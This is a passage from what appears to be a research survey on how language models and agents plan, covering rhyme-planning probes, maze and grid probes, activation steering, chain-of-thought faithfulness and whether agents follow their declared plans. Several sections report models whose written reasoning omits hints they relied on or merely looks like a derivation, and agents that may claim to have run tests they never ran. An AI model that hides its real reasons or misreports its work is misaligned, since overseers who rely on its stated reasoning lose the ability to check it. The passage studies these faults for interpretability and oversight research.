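|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Changing the single most effective layer there switched the rhyme in 63% of completions, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The last word before the line break determined the rhyme up to about layer 30, and the line break determined it after that. Five attention heads, which are units of the model's attention layers, did most of this transfer. The other models had much of the same information at the line break but did not seem to use it.

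### How much the studies disagree

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues also tried steering at the line break, which had a strong effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* does not cover Gemma-2, so their results agree for every model in which both studies tested the line break.

Maar and colleagues call it forward planning if activations at the last word of a line encode the coming rhyme and steering those activations changes the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* describes the same effect as the model relying on the word it has just read. The second description is safer, because changing "fright" to "fear" at the last word is like changing 6 to 20 in the counting model. The model may look back later and find a different word to rhyme with, as Hanna and Ameisen's graphs suggest Qwen-3 does.

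This argument doesn't prove that the other models never plan. A model could choose its next rhyme while processing the last word of the first line, and patching the line break would miss this. Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't depend only on the line break. Maar and colleagues found that it could still rhyme and plan well when they stopped it from attending to either the last word or the line break alone, but not when they blocked both.

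*Where's the Plan?* measures only whether the final rhyme changes, so it does not contribute to the dispute about backward planning. That dispute is between the other two studies, which both include Qwen-3 and use similar definitions. Both ask whether the earlier words make the rhyme more likely, but they test this differently:

- **The comparison.** Maar and colleagues look for any improvement over chance, so a small effect is enough. Hanna and Ameisen look for a difference between two versions of a line while steering pushes the model towards the same rhyme in both. The steering could hide a small effect.
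- **The intervention.** Maar and colleagues chose the layer and token where steering worked best for each model and pair of rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen changed features that they had found with a rule which, as they acknowledge, misses many relevant ones. The rhyme often failed to switch, and in those cases the words before it had less reason to change.
- **The distance.** A model that looks back a few words before the end can still prepare for "night" by writing "in the". Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such local planning in a small minority of couplets from their largest model. This might be enough to beat chance in Maar and colleagues' test, but it isn't planning a whole line.

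The topic of the poem could also raise the scores in Maar and colleagues' test. A first line ending in "night" is likely to be about darkness, and a second line about darkness may end in "light" even if the model never planned that word. Their steered lines are better evidence than their normal ones, because in those the first line was written for a different rhyme.

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in definition and method. The results suggest that many models prepare for the rhyme in some way, but they are weak evidence that most models choose the final word before starting the line. The evidence is stronger for Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B, though their activations at the line break might represent only the sound of the previous line's ending. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, researchers found features for particular words it might use next.

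Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern in short answers such as "an elephant". When they steered a model towards "whale" at the end of the question, it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. This happened in all 23 models, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's smallest Qwen-3 models never wrote "an". The prompts may explain some of the difference, because Maar and colleagues always included one example answer with "a" and one with "an", while Hanna and Ameisen gave a single example. The steering might also have changed the article directly, a possibility that Hanna and Ameisen ruled out in their experiment.

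### Mistakes that fit a mistaken map

When an agent acts in an environment, researchers can compare what they decode with a series of its choices. Arghal and colleagues did this in Project Telos with their maze agent, GPT-OSS-20B. The prompt showed the whole maze, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and the model had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

They decoded the rough map of the maze from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its written reasoning. A probe predicted whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small neural network got about 70% of squares right, while a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at most 39%.

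The decoded maps were blurred. The probe labelled most goal squares correctly, but it also labelled many surrounding squares as the goal. On the largest mazes, only 7% of the squares it labelled as the goal really were, according to Arghal and colleagues' conference poster. The most likely square for the goal and the most likely square for the agent were each, on average, less than two steps from the true position.

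Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's moves made sense on its decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best available according to that map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were correct on the map. For example, if the goal is directly above the agent but the map puts it above and to the right, moving right is correct only on the map. They conclude that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

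This is plausible, but the 57.9% is weaker evidence than it seems. In open space, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a randomly wrong map will also make some mistakes look correct. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often this would happen. In most conditions, the true maze also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. When the map and the maze disagreed about a move, the model usually did what was right in the maze. On 15 × 15 mazes, 61.1% of the moves that were wrong on the map were correct in the true maze.

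### Decoding a plan all at once

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves. The decoder predicted all ten at once, because one that sees its own earlier predictions can produce a plausible route that the model never represented.

They compared activations from before the model's written reasoning with activations from just after it. The decoder predicted the first move correctly in 41.5% of cases before reasoning and 66.5% after. For longer sequences the order reversed, and activations from before reasoning were better for predicting five or more moves. From those, the decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing:

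(1/4)^5 ≈ 0.001

But random guessing is easy to beat, because moves in a maze are not independent. Suppose the model keeps going in the same direction 70% of the time. Guessing one direction for all five moves would then be right in 0.25 × 0.7^4 ≈ 6% of cases, without any knowledge of the model's plan. The 70% is invented, but the example shows that a success rate of 7.3% could reflect little more than a habit of going straight.

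The decoded map also became less accurate during reasoning. The share of squares the probe got right fell from 75% to 60%, and the share of goals it found fell from 83% to 56%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing the maze to choosing its next move. Once the model has written out its reasoning, it may no longer need a detailed map because it can refer back to what it wrote.

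These results don't establish that the model uses the decoded map. The researchers tested this by replacing the model's activations with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers did change the move, but only at the tokens that described the maze or at the token just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the maze is much like giving it a different maze, so this result doesn't show that the decoded map caused the change. The researchers think the information may be spread over many layers, and they leave open whether the map affects the move.

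### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that often alternated between the same two actions. They wanted to know whether these agents failed to represent the better action, or represented it but didn't choose it. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The first environment was a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent could see only neighbouring squares, although the prompt listed everything it had discovered so far. The researchers defined the value of a move as

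value = −(shortest distance to the goal after the move)

and counted unexplored squares as open. They then trained a linear probe to predict the values of the four moves from activations at the end of the prompt.

The second environment was WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent earns more reward when its purchase better matches an instruction. Nobody can calculate the best click, so the researchers had the model continue 40 times from each of several possible clicks and averaged the rewards for each click. A probe predicted which of two products had the higher average reward.

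In both environments, the model was often wrong when the probe was right, while the reverse was much less common:

| Model | Grid: only the probe right | Grid: only the model right | WebShop: only the probe right | WebShop: only the model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

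In the grid, the smaller Qwen model chose the wrong move in 58.6% of states, and in almost all of those states the probe picked the right one. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent which action is better but don't reliably use that information to choose.

The counting model's probe could compute 14 even though the model had represented only 6. Similarly, the grid probe might work out a move's value from the positions of the agent, the goal and the obstacles, even if the model never did so. This is less likely because the probe could only take weighted sums of the activations, yet it still ranked moves correctly when the agent had to go around an obstacle, where straight-line reasoning fails. But the researchers trained the probe on correct answers, and the model may not have combined the same information in the same way.

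The values are also open to question. In the grid, an agent that takes a longer route through squares it knows to be open may be acting sensibly, but the researchers count this as a mistake if an unexplored route looks shorter. In WebShop, the value of a click depends on what the same model tends to do next, so a click on an excellent product can get a low value if the model usually moves on without buying it.

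The WebShop percentages also apply only to pages where the model chose at least two different products when Luo and colleagues sampled its choice repeatedly. They excluded searches because an agent can type anything into a search box. The model may use its internal values more reliably when it has a clear favourite.

This study seems to contradict Project Telos, which traced many of GPT-OSS-20B's errors to an inaccurate map, but the difference may come from the tasks. Luo and colleagues' grids had only 25 squares, and the prompt listed the known ones by coordinates. A linear probe recovered 96% of the squares from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, which left little room for errors caused by an inaccurate map. In both studies, GPT-OSS-20B also wrote out reasoning before it acted. Luo and colleagues took their measurements before this reasoning, so the model could have lost track of the better move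 while reasoning.

### Steering towards the better action

Luo and colleagues next tried to make the models act on the decoded values by pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associates with a higher value. This had little effect on the models' choices, and a larger push helped only in some layers. A direction that can be used to read a value therefore does not always work for changing the behaviour that should depend on it.

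They had more success with a method they call Natural Value Transport, which copies the way activations change when the values really change. In the grid, they gave the model two prompts that were identical except that one square was blocked in one and free in the other. They recorded the differences in the activations and in the decoded values, and fitted a matrix B to many such pairs:

change in activations ≈ B × change in values

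To make a move more attractive, a program multiplies the desired change in values by B and adds the result to the activations. In later layers, this consistently shifted the models' preferences towards the action the probe favoured, while changes of the same size in shuffled or random directions did not.

The researchers then let the probe choose the better action at each step and used the new method to push the model towards it:

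| Model | Grid: share of goals reached | WebShop: average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

All the results improved, though some of the gains are small. In the grid test, GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal on only six more of the 100 maps. The program also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the edge of the grid with the probe's highest-ranked legal move, and some of the improvement may have come from these corrections.

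The results show that the models' choices respond to this kind of change in their activations. They don't show how much the models used the values before steering, because steering adds information from the probe, often at several times the original strength. Steering was also far from fully effective. For the smaller Qwen model, the probe picked the best move in about 98% of grid states, but the steered model reached the goal on only 30% of the maps.

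Even very effective steering may not explain what causes a behaviour. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied the smaller Qwen2.5 model on live websites, where 32.6% of its actions referred to buttons or boxes missing from the list it had been given. For instance, it might try to type into a search box on a page that had none. Given one invented action and one valid one, a probe could tell which was which 80% of the time before the model had written anything.

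Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. But steering lost much of its effect after a small change to how the prompt listed the available actions. If the direction represented the model's intention to search, its effect should not depend so heavily on the format of a list. Aghzal and colleagues also tried to find the parts of the network responsible, but changing the most promising ones corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions.

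## Whether agents follow the plans they state

Studying a network's activations takes skilled work and access to the model. Language agents also write their plans and reasoning in ordinary words, and anyone who runs them can easily collect this text. A written plan already links a goal to steps in a simple structure.

The best argument for relying on the text an agent writes as it works is that a model generally has to write down intermediate results to complete a long task. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before producing a token. If it writes a result down, it can start again from the first layer with that result as input. A model may choose a rhyme in advance without writing it down, but it probably can't do a calculation with hundreds of steps without writing down intermediate results. People can read these results and stop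 an agent with a dangerous plan before it acts.

There is some evidence that agents follow the plans they state. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. On hard competition math problems, almost every response contained at least one step that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. Fewer responses did on easier problems. They also cite earlier findings that when a model needs written reasoning to do a task, the reasoning tends to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what produces the answer.

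### Turning written reasoning into a graph

Researchers draw graphs to show which sentences or steps in a piece of reasoning depend on which, because the order of the sentences does not show this. The sentences or steps are the nodes, and the dependencies are the links. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), each link also has a type, such as inference or repetition, and a number for its strength.

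Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, find the links by experiment. They measure how much a sentence matters to the final answer as follows:

1. They cut the response just before the sentence and have the model continue to a final answer, 100 times.
2. They cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first set, they discard continuations that begin with a sentence similar in meaning to the original.
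4. They compare how often each final answer occurs in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

importance = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time without the sentence and 80% of the time with it, and every wrong answer is the same. The importance is then 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. If the sentence didn't change the shares, the importance would be 0.

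The same continuations give the links between sentences. The strength of the link from sentence S to a later sentence F is:

P(F appears | S is kept) − P(F appears | S is replaced)

If the model later checks its arithmetic in 80% of continuations with S and 30% without it, the link has a strength of 0.5. A negative strength means that S makes F less likely.

In the main example, the model must work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first considers the answer 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero does not count, so the right answer is 19. The model's chance of answering correctly falls between sentences 6 and 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal and then to binary. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer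 immediately, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the calculation at that point.

Resampling captures indirect effects as well as direct ones. To isolate the direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model from attending to one sentence and measured how much the probabilities of the words in each later sentence changed. In the same example, this gave the following links:

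- Recheck the answer "20 bits" (sentence 12) → notice that it conflicts with "19 bits" (43) → return to the conflict (65)
- Recheck the answer "20 bits" (12) → explain that leading zeros do not count (66)
- Calculate the decimal value, 419,430 (32) → decide to check it (46)
- Calculate the decimal value (32) → confirm it (59)

One study covered 20 responses to ten mathematics problems. Sentences that stated a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect on the final answer than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. This makes sense if the choice of plan largely determines which calculations follow, as the choice of branch in a goal tree largely determines the steps below it.

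The method takes a lot of computation, since resampling every sentence in an average response of 144 sentences requires about 14,000 continuations. The two ways of finding links also agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. And a sentence may score near zero even though the answer depends on it, if the model would have written something equally useful in its place.

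### Links that readers see

An easier way to find the links is to read the text. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts steps into 8 types and links into 14. Some of the links resemble those in a goal tree. For example, an "execute" link runs from a plan to a step that carries it out, and a "decompose" link runs from a broad plan to a more detailed one. The researchers labelled 31 responses by hand, with close agreement, and then used language models to label another 1,260.

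In reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, the final answer did not depend on 79.6% of the mistaken steps, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Only 14.4% of the mistakes led to a wrong answer, so someone who flagged every error would mostly flag harmless ones.

The links that readers see between a model's reasoning steps may not be the ones that influence the model. Lee and colleagues compared their graphs with the attention experiment from *Thought Anchors*, using mathematics responses from QwQ-32B. The experiment predicted the readers' links no better than a rule that linked each step to the few steps just before it. The model may not use its steps as the text suggests, or the experiment may be too noisy to detect links between distant sentences. Either way, a graph based on reading alone is weak evidence of what influenced the model.

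### Do agents carry out their declared plans?

An agent's plan makes predictions that are easier to test, because the log shows what the agent did next. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models on four benchmarks: household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). Each agent first chose one of four planning methods and wrote a plan:

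- **Predefined:** a fixed list of steps, which the agent commits to following without changes.
- **Sequential:** one step at a time, with changes to the rest of the plan if necessary.
- **Hierarchical:** subgoals, each broken down into smaller tasks.
- **Search:** several competing plans, from which the agent picks the best.

The agent then worked in a standard ReAct loop, in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result. The plan was in its prompt, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. Afterwards, a program tried to match each step of the plan to an action in the log. The agent counted as following its plan if the program could match every checkable step in the declared order. Extra actions didn't count against it, so an agent that looked at a second countertop while fetching a mug could still pass.

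The table shows the share of runs in which the agent kept its plan, averaged over three repetitions:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Agents were much less likely to keep long plans than short ones. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept 73.3% of plans with up to three steps, 39.2% of those with four or five, 31.2% with six or seven, 10.0% with eight to ten, and 5.9% with more than ten.

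Some decline with plan length is inevitable, because missing one step counts as failing to follow the plan. An agent with a 90% chance of following each step would follow 73% of three-step plans and 28% of twelve-step plans. The measured decline is steeper. This may be because long plans tend to accompany harder tasks, or because the plan has less influence as the prompt fills up with later actions and results.

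It is not always clear whether an agent has followed its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, although the decline with length is too large to be just noise.

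### When it makes sense to leave the plan

More seriously, the check counts sensible changes of plan as failures. Suppose the coffee agent plans to open the drawer, take its staff card and go to the kitchen. If it sees the card on the desk, it should skip the drawer, but then it fails the check. Oota and colleagues' definition of a sequential plan allows the agent to revise later steps, yet the program still looks for all the original steps in order. DeepSeek-V4 chose sequential planning for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks in each repetition.

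The objection explains only part of the gap, because agents also broke predefined plans, which they had committed to following without changes. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 followed 56.6% of its sequential plans but only 29.0% of its predefined ones, which were slightly longer on average. For Qwen3.6-35B, the figures were 51.0% and 25.8%. Some of these departures may have been sensible, but the written plans predicted the agents' actions poorly.

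Other studies confirm that changing a plan can help. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) let web agents revise their plans once, after a subgoal failed. The agents then completed more subgoals and tasks, even though their revised plans were less similar than the originals to plans based on expert annotations.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs by coding agents that were given a plan instead of writing their own. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix the code and check the fix. When the researchers moved the test to after the fix, an agent based on the model Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. Writing the test first is usually better because it confirms that the bug exists.

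Instead of simply passing or failing each run, Liu and colleagues combine three scores between 0 and 1:

compliance = (phases covered × phases in order × absence of other phases)^(1/3)

Suppose an agent reproduces the bug before looking at the code, then fixes the code and checks the fix. It covers all four phases of the plan, but at most three of them are in the right order. If it does nothing outside the plan, its compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.91, whereas Oota and colleagues' check would count the same run as a failure.

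When given the standard plan, two of the four models followed it significantly more closely in successful runs than in failed ones. GPT-5 mini showed no significant difference, partly because it often skipped the test on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rates of all four models, which suggests that they sometimes stopped taking it into account. These studies did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow their plans more closely.

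### Making the software enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues also replaced the general loop with four programs, one for each planning method. The program for hierarchical plans, for example, assigns the subgoals and combines the results. The program controls what the model works on next, but the model still decides how to carry out each step.

The table shows the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 completed. The last column shows the share for the single planning method that turned out best when used for every task in a benchmark.

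| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt only | Model's chosen method, enforced | Best single method, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

Enforcement helped a great deal on ALFWorld but much less on software repairs. On Mind2Web, it only made up for the harm done by putting a plan in the prompt. The models were also bad at choosing a method, doing no better than when the same mix of methods was assigned to tasks at random.

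Some of the gain on ALFWorld comes from extra attempts rather than from keeping to a plan. In search, the best method, the program carries out up to four competing plans, each from a fresh start, and a language model picks the best run. But three runs of the ordinary loop with the same kind of judge reached only 52.6%, so extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. Hierarchical plans, which don't need fresh starts, reached 84.0%. This result may be more relevant in practice, because an agent that has already sent an email or made a payment can't start afresh.

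Both methods also called the model more often than the ordinary loop did, and agents often succeeded without finishing their plans. With hierarchical plans, DeepSeek-V4 completed every step within its budget in only 37.1% of ALFWorld tasks. The experiment therefore shows that software that controls an agent can make it more capable, but not how much of the benefit comes from following the plan.

Enforcement also helps anyone who wants an accurate goal-to-step structure. The program determines the order of the steps, as it does in a BDI agent, so the plan is a reliable record of what the agent was working on and when. The plan doesn't show whether the agent did each step properly, and enforced goal graphs have the same weakness.

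### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

An agent may also act in line with a plan that has no influence on it. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the prompt, Devstral-small still went through the standard phases in most runs, presumably because it had learned them in training. Researchers can test for influence by changing the plan. When the plan left out the phase for reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote tests to reproduce it less often than when they had no plan, so the plan did have some influence.

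The same question applies to the reasoning a model writes before giving an answer. The model might work out the answer internally and then write steps that only look like a derivation. Two studies from September 2026 test this in different ways, and their results suggest different answers.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, provide the more encouraging evidence. They gave models puzzles with invented names, such as finding the rival of Grunkum's guide. Suppose the prompt says that Grunkum's guide is Talvo, Talvo's rival is Besk, and Merrin's rival is Oshel. The model writes "Talvo" as its first step and answers "Besk". The researchers then run a version in which Grunkum's guide is Merrin, and copy the activations from where the model wrote "Merrin" into the original run, at the point where it wrote "Talvo". If the model uses its written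 step, its answer should change to "Oshel".

Qwen3-4B changed its answer to the predicted name in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers put the same activations at random positions. This is good evidence that the model used what it had written. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed its answer in this way in 54.8% of cases, with the rate falling from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step puzzles. This decline goes against the argument that harder tasks make a model depend more on its text, although the larger model didn't show it.

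Most earlier tests edited the written step instead of the activations. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the written step with Qwen3-4B, the answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases, and they conclude that text editing overstates how faithful the reasoning is. But copying activations may understate it, because it changes only one layer of the network. Even when they copied activations to change the original fact in the prompt, the answer switched in only 83% of cases. Their puzzles are also much simpler than real tasks, and they prompted the models to write down every step.

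On the other side, Du and colleagues tested whether readers can tell which steps matter. They measured a step's importance by resampling, much as Bogdan and colleagues did:

importance = P(same final answer | step included) − P(same final answer | before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two seemingly equally important sentences questioning whether it had made a mistake. The first had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. After the second, it found a sign error and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

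Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training a model for this task helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

Du and colleagues also found that, with its "thinking" mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from start to finish in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. This doesn't follow, because each resampled response still contains the rest of the reasoning, and the model may need that reasoning to reach the answer, just as someone who can reliably do long multiplication may need to work it out on paper.

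The two studies are compatible for the same reason. If a model always writes the correct intermediate name in a puzzle, resampling that step won't change the answer, so the step will seem unimportant. But copying in different activations can still show that the answer depends on it. Models may therefore use much of what they write, even though readers can't tell which sentences were decisive.

Neither study tests for influences that the model omits from its text. In other experiments, researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as an expert's opinion, and checked whether the model mentioned it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports similar problems without planted hints, including reasoning that omits important parts of the model's decision.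 A graph of such reasoning could have correct links and still lack the goal or fact that determined the choice.

Researchers can at least compare an agent's stated plan with the log of its actions. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed, the tool's output and any change in what the agent keeps track of. On two agent benchmarks, they found that errors in tracking the situation were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Researchers can use a log to discover that an agent never ran the tests it says it ran, but they can't use it to recover a reason the agent never wrote down.

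## Using the representations to explain, compare and check systems

A goal-to-step structure is worth building if it helps people do something they could not do as well with a log. Its main uses are explaining a system's actions, comparing systems, and checking whether a system does what its makers intended.

### Action influence graphs

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a causal graph to answer "why?" and "why not?" questions about an agent. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning to play a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise an army and attack. The agent could take four actions, and the graph described the game with nine variables.

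An action influence graph is a structural causal model with an action attached to each arrow. A variable can have several equations, one for each action that affects it. The number of supply depots, for example, depends on the number of workers, but only when the agent builds a depot. Variables with no outgoing arrows count as rewards. To explain why the agent built a depot, the program starts from the variable that this action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards:

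supply depots → army units → enemy units and buildings destroyed

Long chains might overwhelm people, so the explanation includes only the variable that the action changes, whatever comes just before the rewards, and the rewards themselves.

To answer a "why not?" question, the program works out the conditions under which the agent would have chosen the other action and reports how they differ from the actual conditions. Suppose someone asks why the agent did not build barracks. The agent has one supply depot, and according to the model it would build barracks if it had three. The answer is therefore that it needs more supply depots first, because its goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

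Madumal and colleagues drew the arrows by hand, and a program learned the equations from the agent's experience during training. They tested the result by using the equations to predict the agent's next action. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, and between 57% and 86% of the time in five simpler environments.

These tests would not reveal a problem with the definition of a reward. In the coffee example, running the machine causes both coffee and noise. Neither has an outgoing arrow, so both would count as rewards, and the program's explanation would be that the agent ran the machine partly to make noise. To prevent this, the modeller has to leave side effects out of the graph, which means deciding in advance what the agent's goals are.

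It is also unclear whether the graph represents the agent's knowledge or that of the people who drew it. The 2019 study showed that a graph drawn by people can predict what the agent does, but it did not look for the same knowledge inside the network. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up, still describes these graphs as capturing causal relationships in the agent's own knowledge of the world.

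### Whether the explanations helped people

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and split into four equal groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing. Three groups could also ask why the agent had or had not taken an action, and got an answer in words with a diagram. Participants then watched eight more clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They scored two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong one.

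| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| A list of variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Causal graph | 10.90 |

People who saw the simpler causal graph predicted the actions significantly better than those who got no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of variables (p = 0.034). People who saw the more detailed graph did not do significantly better than either of those groups. The benefit of the simpler graph was useful but modest. On average, people who saw it predicted about 5.5 of the eight actions correctly, compared with 4.2 for people with no explanation.

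People also rated the simpler graph higher than the list of variables for completeness, detail and satisfaction, but they did not report understanding the agent significantly better. No kind of explanation significantly increased their trust in it. The researchers suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it wasn't a trustworthy player.

Winikoff found no significant gain in trust either, but the explanations may still have helped. A good explanation of a bad decision should make people trust a system less, so a study that only measures whether trust goes up can miss the benefit. Asking people to predict the system's next action is a better test, because their answers are right or wrong.

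Madumal and colleagues always included the goal in an explanation, citing psychological research on how people explain actions. In the later kitchen-robot survey, however, people found the goal alone almost useless. These results are compatible, because the kitchen robot's user had set the goal, while someone watching StarCraft II may not know what supply depots are for. A program that explains actions therefore needs information about what the listener already knows, and the 2019 program was built without any assumptions about this.

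### What two diagrams must share

To compare two systems, we need diagrams that differ only where the systems do. Suppose that robots A and B both get coffee from the office kitchen. A fetches its own staff card, and B borrows a colleague's:

- **A:** fetch own card → have a card → be in the kitchen → have coffee
- **B:** borrow a card → have a card → be in the kitchen → have coffee

One simple measure of similarity is the number of links that appear in both diagrams, divided by the number of distinct links in the two together. A and B have two links in common out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. But this number depends on how somebody drew the diagrams:

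| How the modeller draws the diagrams | Links in common | Distinct links | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| "Fetch own card" and "borrow a card" both become "get a card" | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| B's diagram has an extra node, "door unlocked", before the kitchen | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |

The robots do exactly the same things in all three rows. The comparison is meaningful only if both diagrams have the same level of detail and the researchers decide which nodes match before they look at the result.

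The diagrams must also end in the same outcomes. If B's diagram continues from "have coffee" to "please the boss" and A's ends at "have coffee", B may have a further goal, or the person who drew A's diagram may have stopped too soon.

Even a careful comparison of two runs may not reveal how the robots differ. A might also borrow a card if it lost its own, in which case the two goal trees could be identical. To find out, researchers would have to test both robots in the same situations, including some where the usual route is blocked. A single score treats every link as equally important, but the colleague may care only whether B asked before taking the card, so a list of the links that differ would be more useful to her.

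Differences in detail may be the easiest of these problems to solve. Jørgensen and colleagues' test for a valid abstraction could show whether B's detailed diagram reduces to one like A's. For example, jamming the lock in the detailed diagram should have the same effect as keeping B out of the kitchen in the simple one. They used their test on two models of the same system, so using it to compare two systems would be new.

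### Comparisons between models so far

Researchers have compared parts of how language models get from goals to steps, such as whether a model prepares for a rhyme or how often it keeps to its stated plan. One study found that a single state diagram fitted the customer-service records of four models. In each case, the researchers fixed the task and decided in advance what to look for, which determined the outcomes to compare, the level of detail and the matching rule. None of these studies compared all the links from each model's goals to its actions.

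One obstacle is the lack of a common format. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies related to specifying and checking what language agents do. Some studies represent a plan as a record of thoughts, actions and observations, some as text with embedded tool calls, and some as a graph of components. Dantas and colleagues conclude that the field lacks a standard representation that keeps both the meaning of a plan and the structure needed for formal analysis.

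Representations are also hard to compare in robotics. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) lists nine approaches to making robots explain themselves, and no two use quite the same representation. One uses a graph of AND and OR nodes, in which a robot that has reached a trolley can either pick it up or ask a person to load it. Others use Bayesian networks, which show how the probability of one event depends on others. An arrow in the AND/OR graph means that a step is part of a task, while an arrow in a Bayesian network means that one event makes another more or less likely, so the diagrams would not be comparable even if their nodes matched.

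Even with a shared format, the goal at the top of each tree would remain uncertain, because different goals can fit the same evidence. For now, the safest comparisons between models cover only the steps and intermediate results that researchers can observe or change.

### Turning an intended goal into rules

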